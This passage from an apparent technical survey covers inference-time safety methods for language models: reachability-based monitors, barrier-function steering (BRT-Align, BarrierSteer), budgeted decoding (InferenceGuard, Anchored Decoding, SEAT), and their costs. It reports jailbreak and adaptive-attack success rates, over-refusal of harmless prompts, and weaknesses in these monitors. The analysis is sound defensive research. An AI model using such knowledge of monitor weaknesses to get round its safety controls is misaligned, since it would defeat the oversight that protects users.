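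In the toy case, B becomes more likely than A once w_B · u exceeds w_A · u by ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. The same change can make C very unlikely but, as with the Gibbs rule, never impossible. This is also true at earlier layers, so steering alone cannot guarantee that a token is excluded, as a hard mask can. But one change to the hidden state shifts probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so the decoder does not have to score candidates one by one.

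### Generation as a dynamical system

Control theory describes a machine by its state and a rule that gives the next state. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply this description to text. The exact state of the model is its key-value cache, which holds vectors for every earlier token at every layer, together with the current logits. Because the cache grows with each token, they replace it with a single vector of fixed length, the layer-20 embedding of the latest token. They also assume greedy decoding, so that each vector has only one successor:

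zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ + uₜ).

This simplification loses information because the real next state depends on the whole cache. Two prefixes can have almost the same layer-20 vector but different caches, and if one ends safely and the other does not, no function of z can be right about both. The model limits this loss by attending to all the earlier tokens when it computes the latest token's vector. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which develops a similar analysis for AI agents, keeps more of the past by encoding a window of earlier observations and actions.

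Assuming greedy decoding also hides risk, such as the one-in-five chance of a violation after B when the base model samples.

### Learning the tube

Karnik and Bansal call their method BRT-Align, after the backward reachable tube. They define failure with a classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, that estimates the probability c that a text is offensive. The safety margin at each token is ℓ = 0.5 − c, computed on the text up to that token, and the text fails at any token where ℓ is zero or less.

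The value V(zₜ) is the lowest margin that the text will reach if greedy decoding continues from zₜ to the last token T. A network learns it from the recursion

V(zₜ) = (1 − γ)ℓ(zₜ) + γ min{ ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁) }, with V(z_T) = ℓ(z_T) and γ = 0.99.

This is the discounted worst-margin recursion from earlier, without the maximum over actions. The discount again limits its lookahead, here to 80 tokens if the margin stays at 0.4 and then drops to −0.5, its lowest possible value.

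A simpler variant trains every state on the final margin, V(zₜ) = ℓ(z_T), which is the copied-label target with a graded score. If a reply opens with an insult and then continues politely for so long that the classifier no longer rates the whole text as offensive, only the recursive variant counts it as a failure.

Karnik and Bansal compared both with two earlier methods that steer hidden states. SAP, which Chen, As and Krause introduced in 2025, describes the safe states as a polytope, a region bounded by flat surfaces, and moves a state outside it back towards it. RE-Control, which Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a value function and shifts the state along its gradient. As monitors of completions from Llama2-7b, the four methods classified the following shares correctly:

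| Monitor | Unsafe completions | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, final labels | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| BRT-Align, recursive | 98.5% | 75.0% |

SAP flagged almost everything and RE-Control almost nothing. Their scores may still be informative, because a score can rank texts well even when all of them fall on the same side of a fixed threshold. RE-Control's value function predicts safety at the end of the text, much as the final-label variant does, so a better threshold might have narrowed the gap.

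The recursive variant flags a quarter of safe completions, which is a serious problem if violations are rare. Some of these alarms may be correct by the variant's own definition, because the test used only the final margin as ground truth, so a text that was offensive midway could still count as safe.

On average, the recursive variant warned 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text. In one example, a stranger asks a footballer if he is the new signing and then insults him. The monitor raised the alarm before the insult. However, a monitor that raises many false alarms can more easily give early warnings, since flagging every text at the first token would give the earliest warning possible.

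### Searching for a safer state

When V(z) is above a threshold α, BRT-Align leaves the hidden state z unchanged. Otherwise it samples perturbations ε from a ball of radius R around zero and adds the one with the highest V(z + ε) to z. The model then continues from the perturbed state.

The rule does not select for small perturbations, although Karnik and Bansal describe the perturbation as minimal. If the samples are uniform in the ball, nearly all have a length close to R. In the 1,536 dimensions of Qwen2-1.5B, fewer than one in a million would be shorter than 0.99R. For two of the five models, R also exceeds the norm of the largest layer-20 embedding, so a perturbation can be larger than the original state.

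The table gives the share of safe replies after steering, for prompts that had led to unsafe replies without it. The last column is the recursive variant's R divided by the length of the largest embedding.

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final labels | BRT-Align, recursive | Relative radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
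| Ministral-8B | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

On most models, BRT-Align turns far more unsafe replies into safe ones than the earlier methods do. But the unsafe replies came from greedy decoding, and almost any perturbation can change the text that greedy decoding produces. Since all five models answer most prompts safely, a randomly changed reply would often be safe too. Comparing BRT-Align with random perturbations of the same size would show how much the learned value contributes, but Karnik and Bansal do not report this comparison.

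The steered replies also fit their prompts less well. Coherence, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of prompt and reply, was 0.47 for the recursive variant and 0.56 for SAP on Qwen2-1.5B, 0.42 and 0.55 on Ministral-8B, and 0.56 and 0.59 on Falcon-7B. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, since a harmless reply to an offensive prompt must differ from it, but some of it comes from steering making the text nonsensical. Where Llama2-7b had asked the reader to imagine being in the shoes of a child who had suffered sexual violence, the steered version has "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

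Over all prompts, including those that were safe from the start, the improvement is smaller than one would expect from the table. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of unsafe replies fell from 1.9% to 1.7%. If steering had rescued 67% of the unsafe replies and left the safe ones alone, the share would have fallen to about 0.6%. Across the five models, the actual share is 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points higher than this calculation predicts. The calculation is rough, because the overall figures come from one training run and the rescue rates from five, and both are averages over three datasets. Still, the gap probably arose because steering made some safe replies unsafe. For Qwen2-1.5B, which has the largest gap, the filter intervenes whenever V is at most 0.3, on a scale that ends at 0.5, so it also steers many texts that the monitor would pass.

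### Whether a flagged text is lost

According to Karnik and Bansal, a harmful completion is inevitable once V(zₜ) is zero or less. Their formal definition supports this, because the tube contains only states from which the text fails under every sequence of perturbations. However, the network learns to predict whether the text fails under greedy decoding with no perturbation. These are two of the senses of "unavoidable" distinguished earlier.

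The steering results show that most of the prompts in the table above were outside the tube as formally defined. Each prompt led to an unsafe reply under greedy decoding, so each was on a failing path, however accurate the network is. The recursive filter still steered between 54% and 85% of them to safe replies, which no perturbation in the ball could have done from inside the tube.

In the toy case, an exact V would be negative after both A and C, although only A can still be rescued. A system that stops generation at every flagged state therefore loses A's safe ending, and steering at all of them wastes computation on C. To distinguish A from C, the network would have to learn the version of V with a maximum over perturbations. *From Refusal to Recovery* proposes this version for agents, where a state counts as safe if some action keeps the agent away from failure.

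Steering with the uncontrolled value is still reasonable, because if a perturbed state has a positive V and V is accurate, the text will end safely without further steering. The weakness is that V may be inaccurate, since the network learned from states that the model produces by itself, while the search evaluates states that the model may never produce. Picking the highest of many uncertain predictions favours overestimates, as it does for tokens, and a larger ball contains more states that V might overestimate.

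### Control barrier functions

Reachability predicts the whole path. A control barrier function replaces this prediction with a condition on a single step. It is a function b that is zero or positive on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026), a paper on robots, gives the condition for systems that move in discrete steps, which is

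b(next state) ≥ (1 − a) × b(current state), with a between 0 and 1.

If a = 0.1 and b is now 0.4, the next value must be at least 0.36. After k steps, b is at least (1 − a)ᵏ times its starting value, so it can approach zero but never fall below it. A system that starts in the safe set and meets the condition at every step therefore never leaves the set, which control engineers call forward invariance. The condition also rules out a single step that uses up most of the margin.

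All of this depends on every state in the safe set having an action that meets the condition. An ordinary safety score does not ensure that. In the toy case, the earlier margins were 1 for the prompt, 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C, 0.5 for safe endings and −1 for unsafe ones. If we use these margins as b and set a = 0.7, the first token must have a margin of at least 0.3. The rule therefore rejects A, which has a safe ending, and permits C. After C, the next margin must be at least 0.12, but every ending has −1, so no action meets the condition.

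The worst-margin value from reachability, with the maximum over actions, works as b. Its values are 0.5 at the start, 0.2 after A, 0.5 after B and −1 after C. The value after the first token must now be at least 0.15, so the rule permits A and B and rejects C. After A or B, the safe ending also passes. This holds in general when the value is undiscounted and exact, because the recursion makes V at a state no greater than the best V among its successors, so some action always keeps V from falling. The one-step check takes little compute because the lookahead was already done when computing b.

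A hidden state can stay in the safe set and still come close to its boundary. To keep it further inside, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a penalty that grows without limit as b approaches a chosen minimum margin. They analyse an idealized transformer that changes continuously, and alter the first token's embedding to control a toxicity score on the last token. In 150 simulations with only two tokens and a required margin of 0.1, the median run came within 0.080 of the toxicity threshold with a standard barrier filter and within 0.340 with theirs.

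Singh and colleagues found that the margin still fell below 0.1 in 1.3% of their runs, although their theorem rules this out. They suggest this may be because the theorem assumes continuous correction, while the program corrects at intervals. They also note that, for any steering method, the necessary correction grows without bound when the first token barely affects the last token's score. If the decoder limits the size of its corrections, the guarantee no longer holds. They make no claim about deployed models.

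Barrier functions were first applied to language models at the token level. Miyaoka and Inoue introduced CBF-LLM in 2024 as a constraint on next-token probabilities. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes an add-on filter of this type that removes undesirable words to keep toxicity below a threshold. If the filter's score depends only on the text so far, the filter can lead the decoder to C. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes the same criticism of many stepwise guardrails, and contrasts them with self-driving cars, where engineers work backward from collisions to decide which manoeuvres to forbid.

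### BarrierSteer

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply barrier functions to hidden states and learn b from examples. They ran nine jailbreak attacks on each model for 320 harmful requests, labelled every response with a classifier, and gave each response's label to the layer-20 states of all its tokens. This produced about 2.75 million labelled states per model. They then trained four small networks to score these states. The loss penalizes a safe state if any of the four scores is negative, and an unsafe state if all four are above −ε.

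As with survival predictors, copying the labels gives the scores some foresight, but this loss does not lead to a survival probability. Take a single network and a state from which a share h of the training responses are safe. The expected loss is

h × max{0, −b} + λ(1 − h) × max{0, b + ε},

where λ is the weight on unsafe examples. It is lowest at b = 0 if h is greater than λ(1 − h), and at b = −ε if h is smaller. With λ = 1, an ideally trained network therefore reports only whether h is above or below one half. Here h also describes responses to jailbreak prompts, so it could be very different for ordinary users.

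During generation, BarrierSteer acts only when a score is negative. It compares the current state zₜ with the previous token's state and computes the step d = zₜ − zₜ₋₁. Then it finds the step u that is closest to d and satisfies

∇b(zₜ) · u + αb(zₜ) ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest. The model continues from zₜ₋₁ + u. For one barrier, the solution is d plus a multiple of ∇b, so the program needs one gradient and no search.

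A short calculation shows what this step does. If the correction is nonzero and b is roughly linear nearby, the new score is

b(zₜ₋₁) + α|b(zₜ)|.

The step restores the score to its value at the previous token and adds α times the size of the current violation. If the score was 0.2 and has fallen to −0.3, a correction with α = 0.1 raises it to about 0.23. Restoring the previous score may be why even α = 0.001 reduced the success of known attacks on Qwen2-1.5B from 23.9% to 0.2%. The approximation could be poor because consecutive states belong to different tokens and may be far apart.

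Tran and colleagues prove that the correction preserves the barrier condition locally, assuming that the control directly sets how the hidden state moves. In a real model, the correction fixes only the current state, and the next token brings a new one that may again be unsafe. There is also no proof that a safe continuation exists from every state that the learned b classifies as safe. Tran and colleagues state that they offer no worst-case guarantee for the text and that one correction may not return the state to the safe set.

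### How well BarrierSteer works

They tested BarrierSteer on 80 harmful requests that it had not seen in training, using the nine known attacks. They also ran an adaptive attack, which optimizes its prompts against the model with the defence switched on. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Known attacks, no defence | Known attacks, SAP | Known attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
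|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the known attacks while raising refusals of harmless prompts by at most four percentage points. The same classifier labelled the training responses and scored the test responses, so any harm it fails to detect is missing from both the training labels and the test results.

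The results against the adaptive attack depend heavily on the steering strength, α. Tran and colleagues write that they used α = 0.01 throughout, but their detailed results show that the figures for three models belong to α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, slightly more often than with no defence, and 61% of the time on Ministral-8B. Stronger steering is not always practical. On Ministral-8B, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 63% to 10% and increased refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 68%.

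On Qwen2-1.5B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Accuracy was just as low at α = 0.001, and SAP and two methods that steer along a fixed direction scored between 12% and 14%. The cause may be something these methods share, such as the layer they modify, rather than the barrier.

On Gemma 2 9B, Tran and colleagues used the learned barrier only to decide when to apply two methods that steer in a fixed direction. Known attacks still succeeded 18.2% and 12.5% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the undefended model and zero for BarrierSteer. Detecting a bad state is therefore not enough, and the direction and size of the correction at each state clearly matter.

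Developers can also combine barriers for different kinds of harm. For scores b₁ to b_K, BarrierSteer uses

b = −(1/κ) ln( Σₖ exp(−κbₖ) ),

which is never greater than the smallest score, so b ≥ 0 implies that every score is at least zero. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm. The share of harmful answers was 22.8% without a defence, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 combined.

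The last figure depends on setting κ to 0.01. It was 4.3% at κ = 1 and 9.0% at κ = 5. Tran and colleagues explain that a small κ takes more of the barriers into account. But κ = 0.01 also lowers the combined score by ln(14)/0.01, or about 264. Unless the individual scores are in the hundreds, b is then far below zero for every state, and each correction is very large. For this experiment they report only the rate of harmful answers, so the effect on harmless ones is unknown. They also set α to 1, which made the same model refuse 77% of harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests.

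### Which approach to use

Tran and colleagues discuss BRT-Align but do not test their method against it. The two papers' safety rates are not comparable because Karnik and Bansal count offensive text, mostly in continuations of ordinary or provocative prompts, while Tran and colleagues count compliance with harmful requests under attack.

BRT-Align has the more suitable target for early warning, because its value describes how the text will continue and its tests measure how soon the alarm comes. For steering, BarrierSteer's correction is better controlled because it is the smallest change that meets the condition, while BRT-Align takes the best-scoring point in a ball, however far away that point is. BarrierSteer has also been tested on harmless prompts and school mathematics, and Karnik and Bansal themselves suggest barrier functions as a way to reduce the loss of coherence.

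The two methods could also be combined. A network could learn the worst-margin value with the maximum over permitted perturbations, and BarrierSteer's step could then enforce it. There would then be a reason to expect that a state the barrier classifies as safe can be kept safe, which the current barrier doesn't provide. Training would be harder because it would require text continuations after many different perturbations, and each continuation takes a run of the model.

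Both methods need access to the model's internal states, unlike a token filter with a separate text classifier. They can also push the model into states it never reaches by itself, where its next-token probabilities may be poor. A token filter only selects from the unmodified model's candidate tokens, so it is the safer choice when fluency matters and good candidates exist. Steering is more useful when good candidates are missing, such as when a jailbreak has made nearly every likely token part of a harmful answer. A hard mask after the steering step can still block exact strings that must never appear.

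## Limits on harm added up over the whole output

So far, a violation has mostly been a yes-or-no event, but some rules limit the total harm in an output. One blunt remark in a reply may be fine when five are not, and each detail revealed about a private person makes that person easier to identify. For such rules, a cost model assigns each token a safety cost, and an output is acceptable if its costs add up to no more than a limit d. A yes-or-no rule is the special case in which a violation costs 1, everything else costs 0, and d lies between 0 and 1.

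### Why a fixed penalty weight is not enough

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step a policy chooses an action, here the next token, and incurs two costs. The task cost is high when the output serves the user badly, and the safety cost is high when it does harm. The aim is to

minimize E[total task cost] subject to E[total safety cost] ≤ d,

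where E is the average over outputs. If half of a policy's outputs have a total of 0 and the other half a total of 2, the average is 1. The policy meets a limit of 1 although half of its outputs exceed it.

A common way to solve the problem is to drop the constraint and minimize task cost + λ × safety cost, where the weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Raising λ lowers the average harm, so a developer can tune it until the average is within the limit. But each unit of harm adds the same penalty, and there is no threshold above which an output becomes unacceptable.

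Suppose a user wants a complaint letter, the cost measures rudeness, the allowance is 1, and there are three possible replies of four tokens each. Quality is the negative of the task cost.

| Reply | Cost of each token | Total | Allowance left after each token | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.4 | 1, 0.9, 0.3, −0.4 | 10 |
| Measured | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.7 | 1, 1, 0.4, 0.3 | 8 |
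| Plain | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |

The penalized score is quality − λ × total. The blunt reply wins if λ is below 2.9, the measured one if λ is between 2.9 and 4.3, and the plain one if λ is higher. If the blunt reply had a quality of 13, the measured one would not win at any λ, because the blunt reply would win below 5.7 and the plain one above it. A decoder that discards replies over the allowance and takes the highest-quality reply left picks the measured one in both cases.

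### Carrying the allowance in the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, removed the constraint from reinforcement learning problems by building it into the state and the objective. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, adapted the idea to text in a decoder named InferenceGuard. The state now consists of the prefix and the remaining allowance z, which starts at d and changes with each token:

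z after the token = (z − cost of the token) / γ.

With γ = 1, this is plain subtraction. Ji and colleagues use γ = 0.999, which discounts later costs slightly, so a cost at the 128th token counts about 0.88 times as much as the same cost at the start. The task cost is unchanged while z is above zero and becomes infinite once z reaches zero. In practice, a large penalty n replaces infinity.

A robot's position doesn't record what the robot did earlier, so z adds information to its state. A text prefix already determines z, since a program can score the prefix again, but storing z means a network doesn't have to reconstruct the sum from hidden states.

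The survival probability now depends on z as well as on the prefix s. With γ = 1 and costs that are never negative,

h(s, z) = Σᵥ p(v | s) × h(sv, z − cost of v),

and at the end h is 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after the first three tokens of the blunt reply, the base model picks the ending that costs 0.7 with probability 0.8 and one that costs 0.1 with probability 0.2. With 0.3 of the allowance left, h is 0.2. With 0.8 left, it would be 1 for the same two endings.

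A decoder that only checks the sign of z would detect the problem at the fourth token. Ji and colleagues considered adding z to ARGS and RE-Control, which choose one token at a time, and found this ineffective because z doesn't affect the choice of token until its sign changes, and after that the decoder can't recover.

### How InferenceGuard searches

InferenceGuard therefore compares blocks of tokens and can use a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that reads the base model's internal states and z. One of its outputs is the probability of finishing with some allowance left, and the other is the expected task cost. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled replies per training prompt, using the result of each complete reply as the label. The decoder then works as follows:

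1. From the partial replies it has kept, it samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. It gives the penalty n to every continuation for which the critic puts the chance of finishing within the allowance at 0.5 or less. It ranks the others by task cost. If the cost models can score unfinished text, it also penalizes continuations that have already used up the allowance.
3. If every continuation gets the penalty, it samples a second time and blocks the tokens that the failed continuations had at the same positions.
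4. It keeps the best 32 and repeats the process until the replies end or reach 128 tokens, then returns the best one.

A version without the critic relies on the cost models' scores for the text so far. In both versions, if the second attempt also fails, the decoder continues with the least bad candidates, so its reply can exceed the allowance.

### What "almost surely" assumes

Ji and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for the reshaped problem has a finite average cost, its outputs stay within the allowance almost surely, meaning with probability one. Any output over the allowance has infinite cost, so if one had a positive probability, the average would be infinite.

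The theorem requires at least one continuation that finishes within the allowance. As with safe endings, ordinary text nearly always has one if stopping early adds no harm, but a prefix like C has none.

The theorem also describes an optimal policy, while InferenceGuard draws a limited number of samples. If only 1% of the base model's replies stay within the allowance, there is a 28% chance that 128 independent complete replies all exceed it. Searching in blocks improves these odds but does not remove the problem. The critic doesn't supply the optimal policy either, because it learned how the base model finishes replies rather than how well a careful decoder could finish them.

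"Safe" here means safe according to the cost model, so an insult that the model scores at zero doesn't count toward the limit. Ji and colleagues also assume that costs are never negative, yet the average costs they report range from −4.2 to 1.5. Unless the program sets negative scores to zero, harmless text can lower the total enough for a later harmful sentence to stay within the limit.

### How well it stayed within the allowance

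The test used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, an allowance of 10, and two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver, which did. Best-of-N samples N complete replies and picks one. Beam search here selects between blocks of 32 tokens. The table shows the share of replies within the allowance and the average helpfulness score from a reward model. N is 200 for best-of-N and 128 for beam search and InferenceGuard.

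| Method | Alpaca, within allowance | Alpaca, reward | Beaver, within allowance | Beaver, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| ARGS, fixed λ | 75.8% | 3.21 | 81.0% | 2.26 |
| Best-of-N, fixed λ | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best-of-N, allowance check | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, fixed λ | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, allowance check | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
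| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard, with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

Replacing the fixed λ with an allowance check improved both safety and reward in all four direct comparisons. On Alpaca, switching from beam search with the check to InferenceGuard without the critic brought the larger gain. Ji and colleagues explain that plain beam search doesn't take its earlier mistakes into account, which suggests that the gain came from the second attempt with blocked tokens. The critic added only 2.9 points on Alpaca and 0.3 on Beaver, so forecasting contributed little here. A reply had at most four blocks, and the cost model could already score unfinished text.

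Even with the critic, about one in eleven Alpaca replies exceeded the allowance. The same cost model guided the search and scored the replies, so the table doesn't measure how many replies a person would call harmful. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to later work.

ARGS scored low on reward because most of its replies were very short. A limit on total harm encourages short replies, because an extra token cannot lower the total if harm scores are never negative. Like a survival threshold, a fixed limit is also stricter for longer replies.

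One reported result seems to show the weakness of a fixed λ, but its two numbers are probably not comparable. With N = 500 and λ = 10, best-of-N had an average cost of −1.44, far below 10, but only 54% of its replies stayed within the allowance. If both numbers described the same total, the 54% would require an average cost of about −11 or lower. The average more likely refers to a single score for the finished reply.

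### Budgets for single tokens that add up

A limit on a total does not always require lookahead. *Anchored Decoding* combines a risky model p_r, which may have memorized copyrighted books, with a safe model p_s trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It limits the total Kullback-Leibler divergence between the decoder's distribution over outputs and the safe model's to at most K. Because the steps' divergences add up over an output, the total stays within K if the steps' budgets kₜ add up to at most K.

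At each step, the decoder samples from the distribution closest to p_r that is within the budget:

pₜ ∝ p_s^(λ/(1+λ)) × p_r^(1/(1+λ)).

This λ is also a Lagrange multiplier, but the program recomputes it at every step so that the divergence equals kₜ. If the risky model is already within the budget, λ is zero.

The decoder needs no forecast because copying the safe model's distribution adds nothing to the running total. It can therefore finish any output it has started without exceeding the limit. InferenceGuard has no such option when every sensible continuation adds harm. A developer could create one by accepting a truncated reply or a fixed refusal, provided that the cost model scores it as zero.

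The price of local budgets is flexibility. Treat the costs in the complaint example as divergences, with K = 1 and an equal budget of 0.25 per token. The measured reply then breaks the budget at its third token, which costs 0.6, although its total is only 0.7. *Anchored Decoding* softens this by carrying unspent budget forward. With k = K divided by the maximum number of tokens,

kₜ = max{0, t × k − divergence already spent}

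for the t-th token. The third token now has a budget of 0.75, so the cost of 0.6 fits. If the same costs came in reverse order, the 0.6 would arrive at the second token, when only 0.4 is available. The decoder can save but not borrow.

Letting the decoder borrow freely from the budget K works worse for copyright. In one variant, the decoder used the risky model until it had used up all of K, then switched to the safe one. Copying tends to begin early in a continuation, which is when this variant restricts the decoder least. The full method instead deducts a debt from the budget at the start if the prompt looks memorized. The debt is the average of the five largest positive values of log(p_r/p_s) among the prompt's tokens.

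*Anchored Decoding* tested this with Llama 3.1 70B and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. Among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, its best results were a fluency of 4.02 out of 5 and 53% correct claims in biographies. The safe model alone scored 3.0 and 9%, and the strongest competing method scored 3.77 and 44%.

Solving each step separately does not necessarily give the best distribution over whole outputs, because the exact weight of a token depends on all its continuations, as it does under the Gibbs rule. The budget can also suppress rare facts that only the larger model has learned.

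K also limits an average over outputs. With 200 tokens and a budget of one nat per token, K is 200. If the safe model would write a certain passage with probability e⁻⁸⁰⁰, this K permits the decoder to write it about a quarter of the time. *Anchored Decoding* describes a variant that limits the log-ratio for every output, which caps the probability of that passage at e⁻⁶⁰⁰ for the same K. The variant achieved a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

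### A smoothed record of risk

A decoder can also track risk over a sequence without setting an allowance. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, built SEAT to resist jailbreaks without refusing questions such as how to kill a process in Linux, where only the word "kill" looks dangerous. SEAT writes several replies in parallel, four by default. At each step, a safety model estimates the probability s(v) that a candidate token v is safe, and the program computes

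Uₜ = Σᵥ p(v)(1 − s(v)) and Rₜ = ρRₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)Uₜ.

U is the risk at the current step. R is an exponential moving average of U that starts at zero and gives older steps less weight. The program computes a safety score for each reply from its R and how that compares with R in the other replies. It refuses only if every reply's score is below a threshold at the same step, and otherwise returns the reply with the highest final score. With ρ = 0.8, a single step with U = 1 adds only 0.2 to R, so one alarming word does not necessarily cause a refusal.

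With SEAT, four kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Vicuna-7B between 0% and 6% of the time, and the model refused 3% and 9% of the prompts in two sets of harmless questions that look harmful. With SafeDecoding, the same attacks succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time, but the model refused 62% and 100% of the harmless questions. Tan and colleagues detect refusals by keyword, so an evasive answer without a stock phrase would not count as a refusal.

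Smoothing explains only part of the improvement. With neither smoothing nor the comparison between replies, SEAT refused 93% and 85% of the harmless questions. Smoothing lowered these figures to 41% and 65%, while attack success rates rose by two to six points. Adding the comparison reduced refusals to 3% and 9%.

R is not a running total, despite the word "accumulation" in the paper's title. If one token in 20 has a risk of 1 and the others have none, R never rises much above 0.2, however long the reply is. A running total would reach 25 after 500 tokens. If blunt remarks are far enough apart, SEAT therefore cannot enforce a rule that allows one but not five.

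A record of past risk also does not predict future risk. In the toy case, suppose the safety model judges each token only by the text up to and including it. U then equals the hazard at each token, which is zero at the first step. At the second step, smoothing leaves R at only 0.18 after A, 0.04 after B and 0.2 after C. Every ending after C is a violation, but R is no higher there than after one harmless use of "kill".

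If the safety model had instead learned to predict how outputs end, U would be a forecast and R an average of old forecasts. An exact survival probability for the current prefix already accounts for all the earlier text, so averaging it with older values only makes it out of date. Some averaging may still help when the predictor is noisy, but it makes the decoder slower to react to a real rise in risk.

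## What lookahead costs

A program would have to score every continuation to calculate a survival probability exactly. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens and n tokens left to write, there are |V|ⁿ continuations. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so a 200-token answer has about 10¹⁰²¹ possible continuations. Automata, rollouts and trained predictors avoid this enumeration, but each requires additional preparation, computation at each token, or memory.

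### A budget for one answer

Suppose a decoder writes a 200-token answer and compares 20 candidates at each step. With 16 rollouts per candidate, it samples 320 continuations per step. A continuation that starts at token t runs for another 200 − t tokens, so one continuation per step adds up to 19,900 tokens over the whole answer. All 320 add up to about 6.4 million tokens, compared with 200 for the base model. A judge also has to label about 64,000 outputs.

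More hardware can run the 320 rollouts at one step in parallel, but the model must still generate each rollout's tokens one after another, and the next step can't start until every rollout is finished. Generating the answer therefore takes about 20,000 sequential passes of the model. At 21 ms per pass, roughly the speed that Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B, that takes seven minutes instead of four seconds.

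A predictor that reads the hidden state after each candidate needs only 4,000 token evaluations, for 20 candidates at each of 200 steps. The candidates share a prefix, so the model can process all 20 as one batch. The same pass also gives the next-token probabilities after each candidate, so the decoder needs no further pass once it has chosen one, and the number of sequential passes stays at about 200. For a single user, a batch of 20 takes little longer than one token, because the GPU spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. On a busy server, the extra evaluations take capacity from other users.

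A small network on top of the current hidden state, called a head, can avoid the extra evaluations by predicting the survival probability after every possible next token at once. The base model already makes one pass per step, so the head adds only a multiplication by a matrix with one row per token. For Llama 3 8B, this matrix has 4,096 × 128,000 = 524 million weights and adds about 6.5% to the arithmetic. But the head has to predict the effect of tokens that the model has not yet processed, so its estimates may be less accurate.

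| Method | Preparation | Tokens processed | Passes in sequence | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 200 | 200 | None |
| Complete answers until one passes | None | 238 on average | 238 on average | None |
| Rollouts for every candidate | None | 6.4 million | 20,000 | 8 GB |
| Predictor on every candidate | Labels and training for each model | 4,000 | 200 | 70 MB |
| Head for all next tokens | Labels and training for each model | 200 | 200 | 1 GB |
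| Steering with a value network | Labels and training for each model | 200 | 200 | 130 MB |
| Precomputed mask | Compiling each rule | 200 | 200 | 800 MB |
| Lookahead with a hidden Markov model | Compiling each rule, usually training | 200 | 200 | 1.6 GB |

The memory figures are rough and assume a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Rollouts need memory because Llama 3 8B stores about 131 KB of keys and values per token, and 320 continuations can hold 64,000 tokens at once. The predictor has 34 million weights, like the one Einbinder and colleagues trained for Mistral 7B, and the value network has about 67 million, like BRT-Align's for Llama2-7b. The table leaves out the judge, which can be as large as the base model.

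The second row is the baseline that any lookahead method has to beat. If the base model finishes safely with probability h, getting an answer that passes takes 200/h tokens on average. That is 238 tokens at h = 0.84, the share of harmless replies in the HH-RLHF test, and it reaches 4,000 only when h falls to 0.05. Hard prompts can take far more than the average, and the user sees nothing until a complete answer has passed. Lookahead at each token is therefore most useful when safe answers are rare or when the user reads the text as the model writes it.

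### Checking less often

A decoder can compare candidates only at every tenth token. This reduces the rollout budget to about 0.6 million tokens and the predictor's to 580 token evaluations, but leaves nine in ten tokens unchecked. In the toy case, a decoder that skipped the check at the first token would write C a fifth of the time and then have no safe ending available. In a longer text, it could return to the last check and try again, unless the user has already read what came after it.

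Comparing whole blocks covers every token, but it reduces only the number of scores. With twenty candidates for each ten-token block, a 200-token answer still takes 4,000 generated tokens, while the number of scores falls from 4,000 to 400. InferenceGuard samples 128 continuations for every 32-token block, so a 128-token reply takes 16,384 sampled tokens even without a second attempt.

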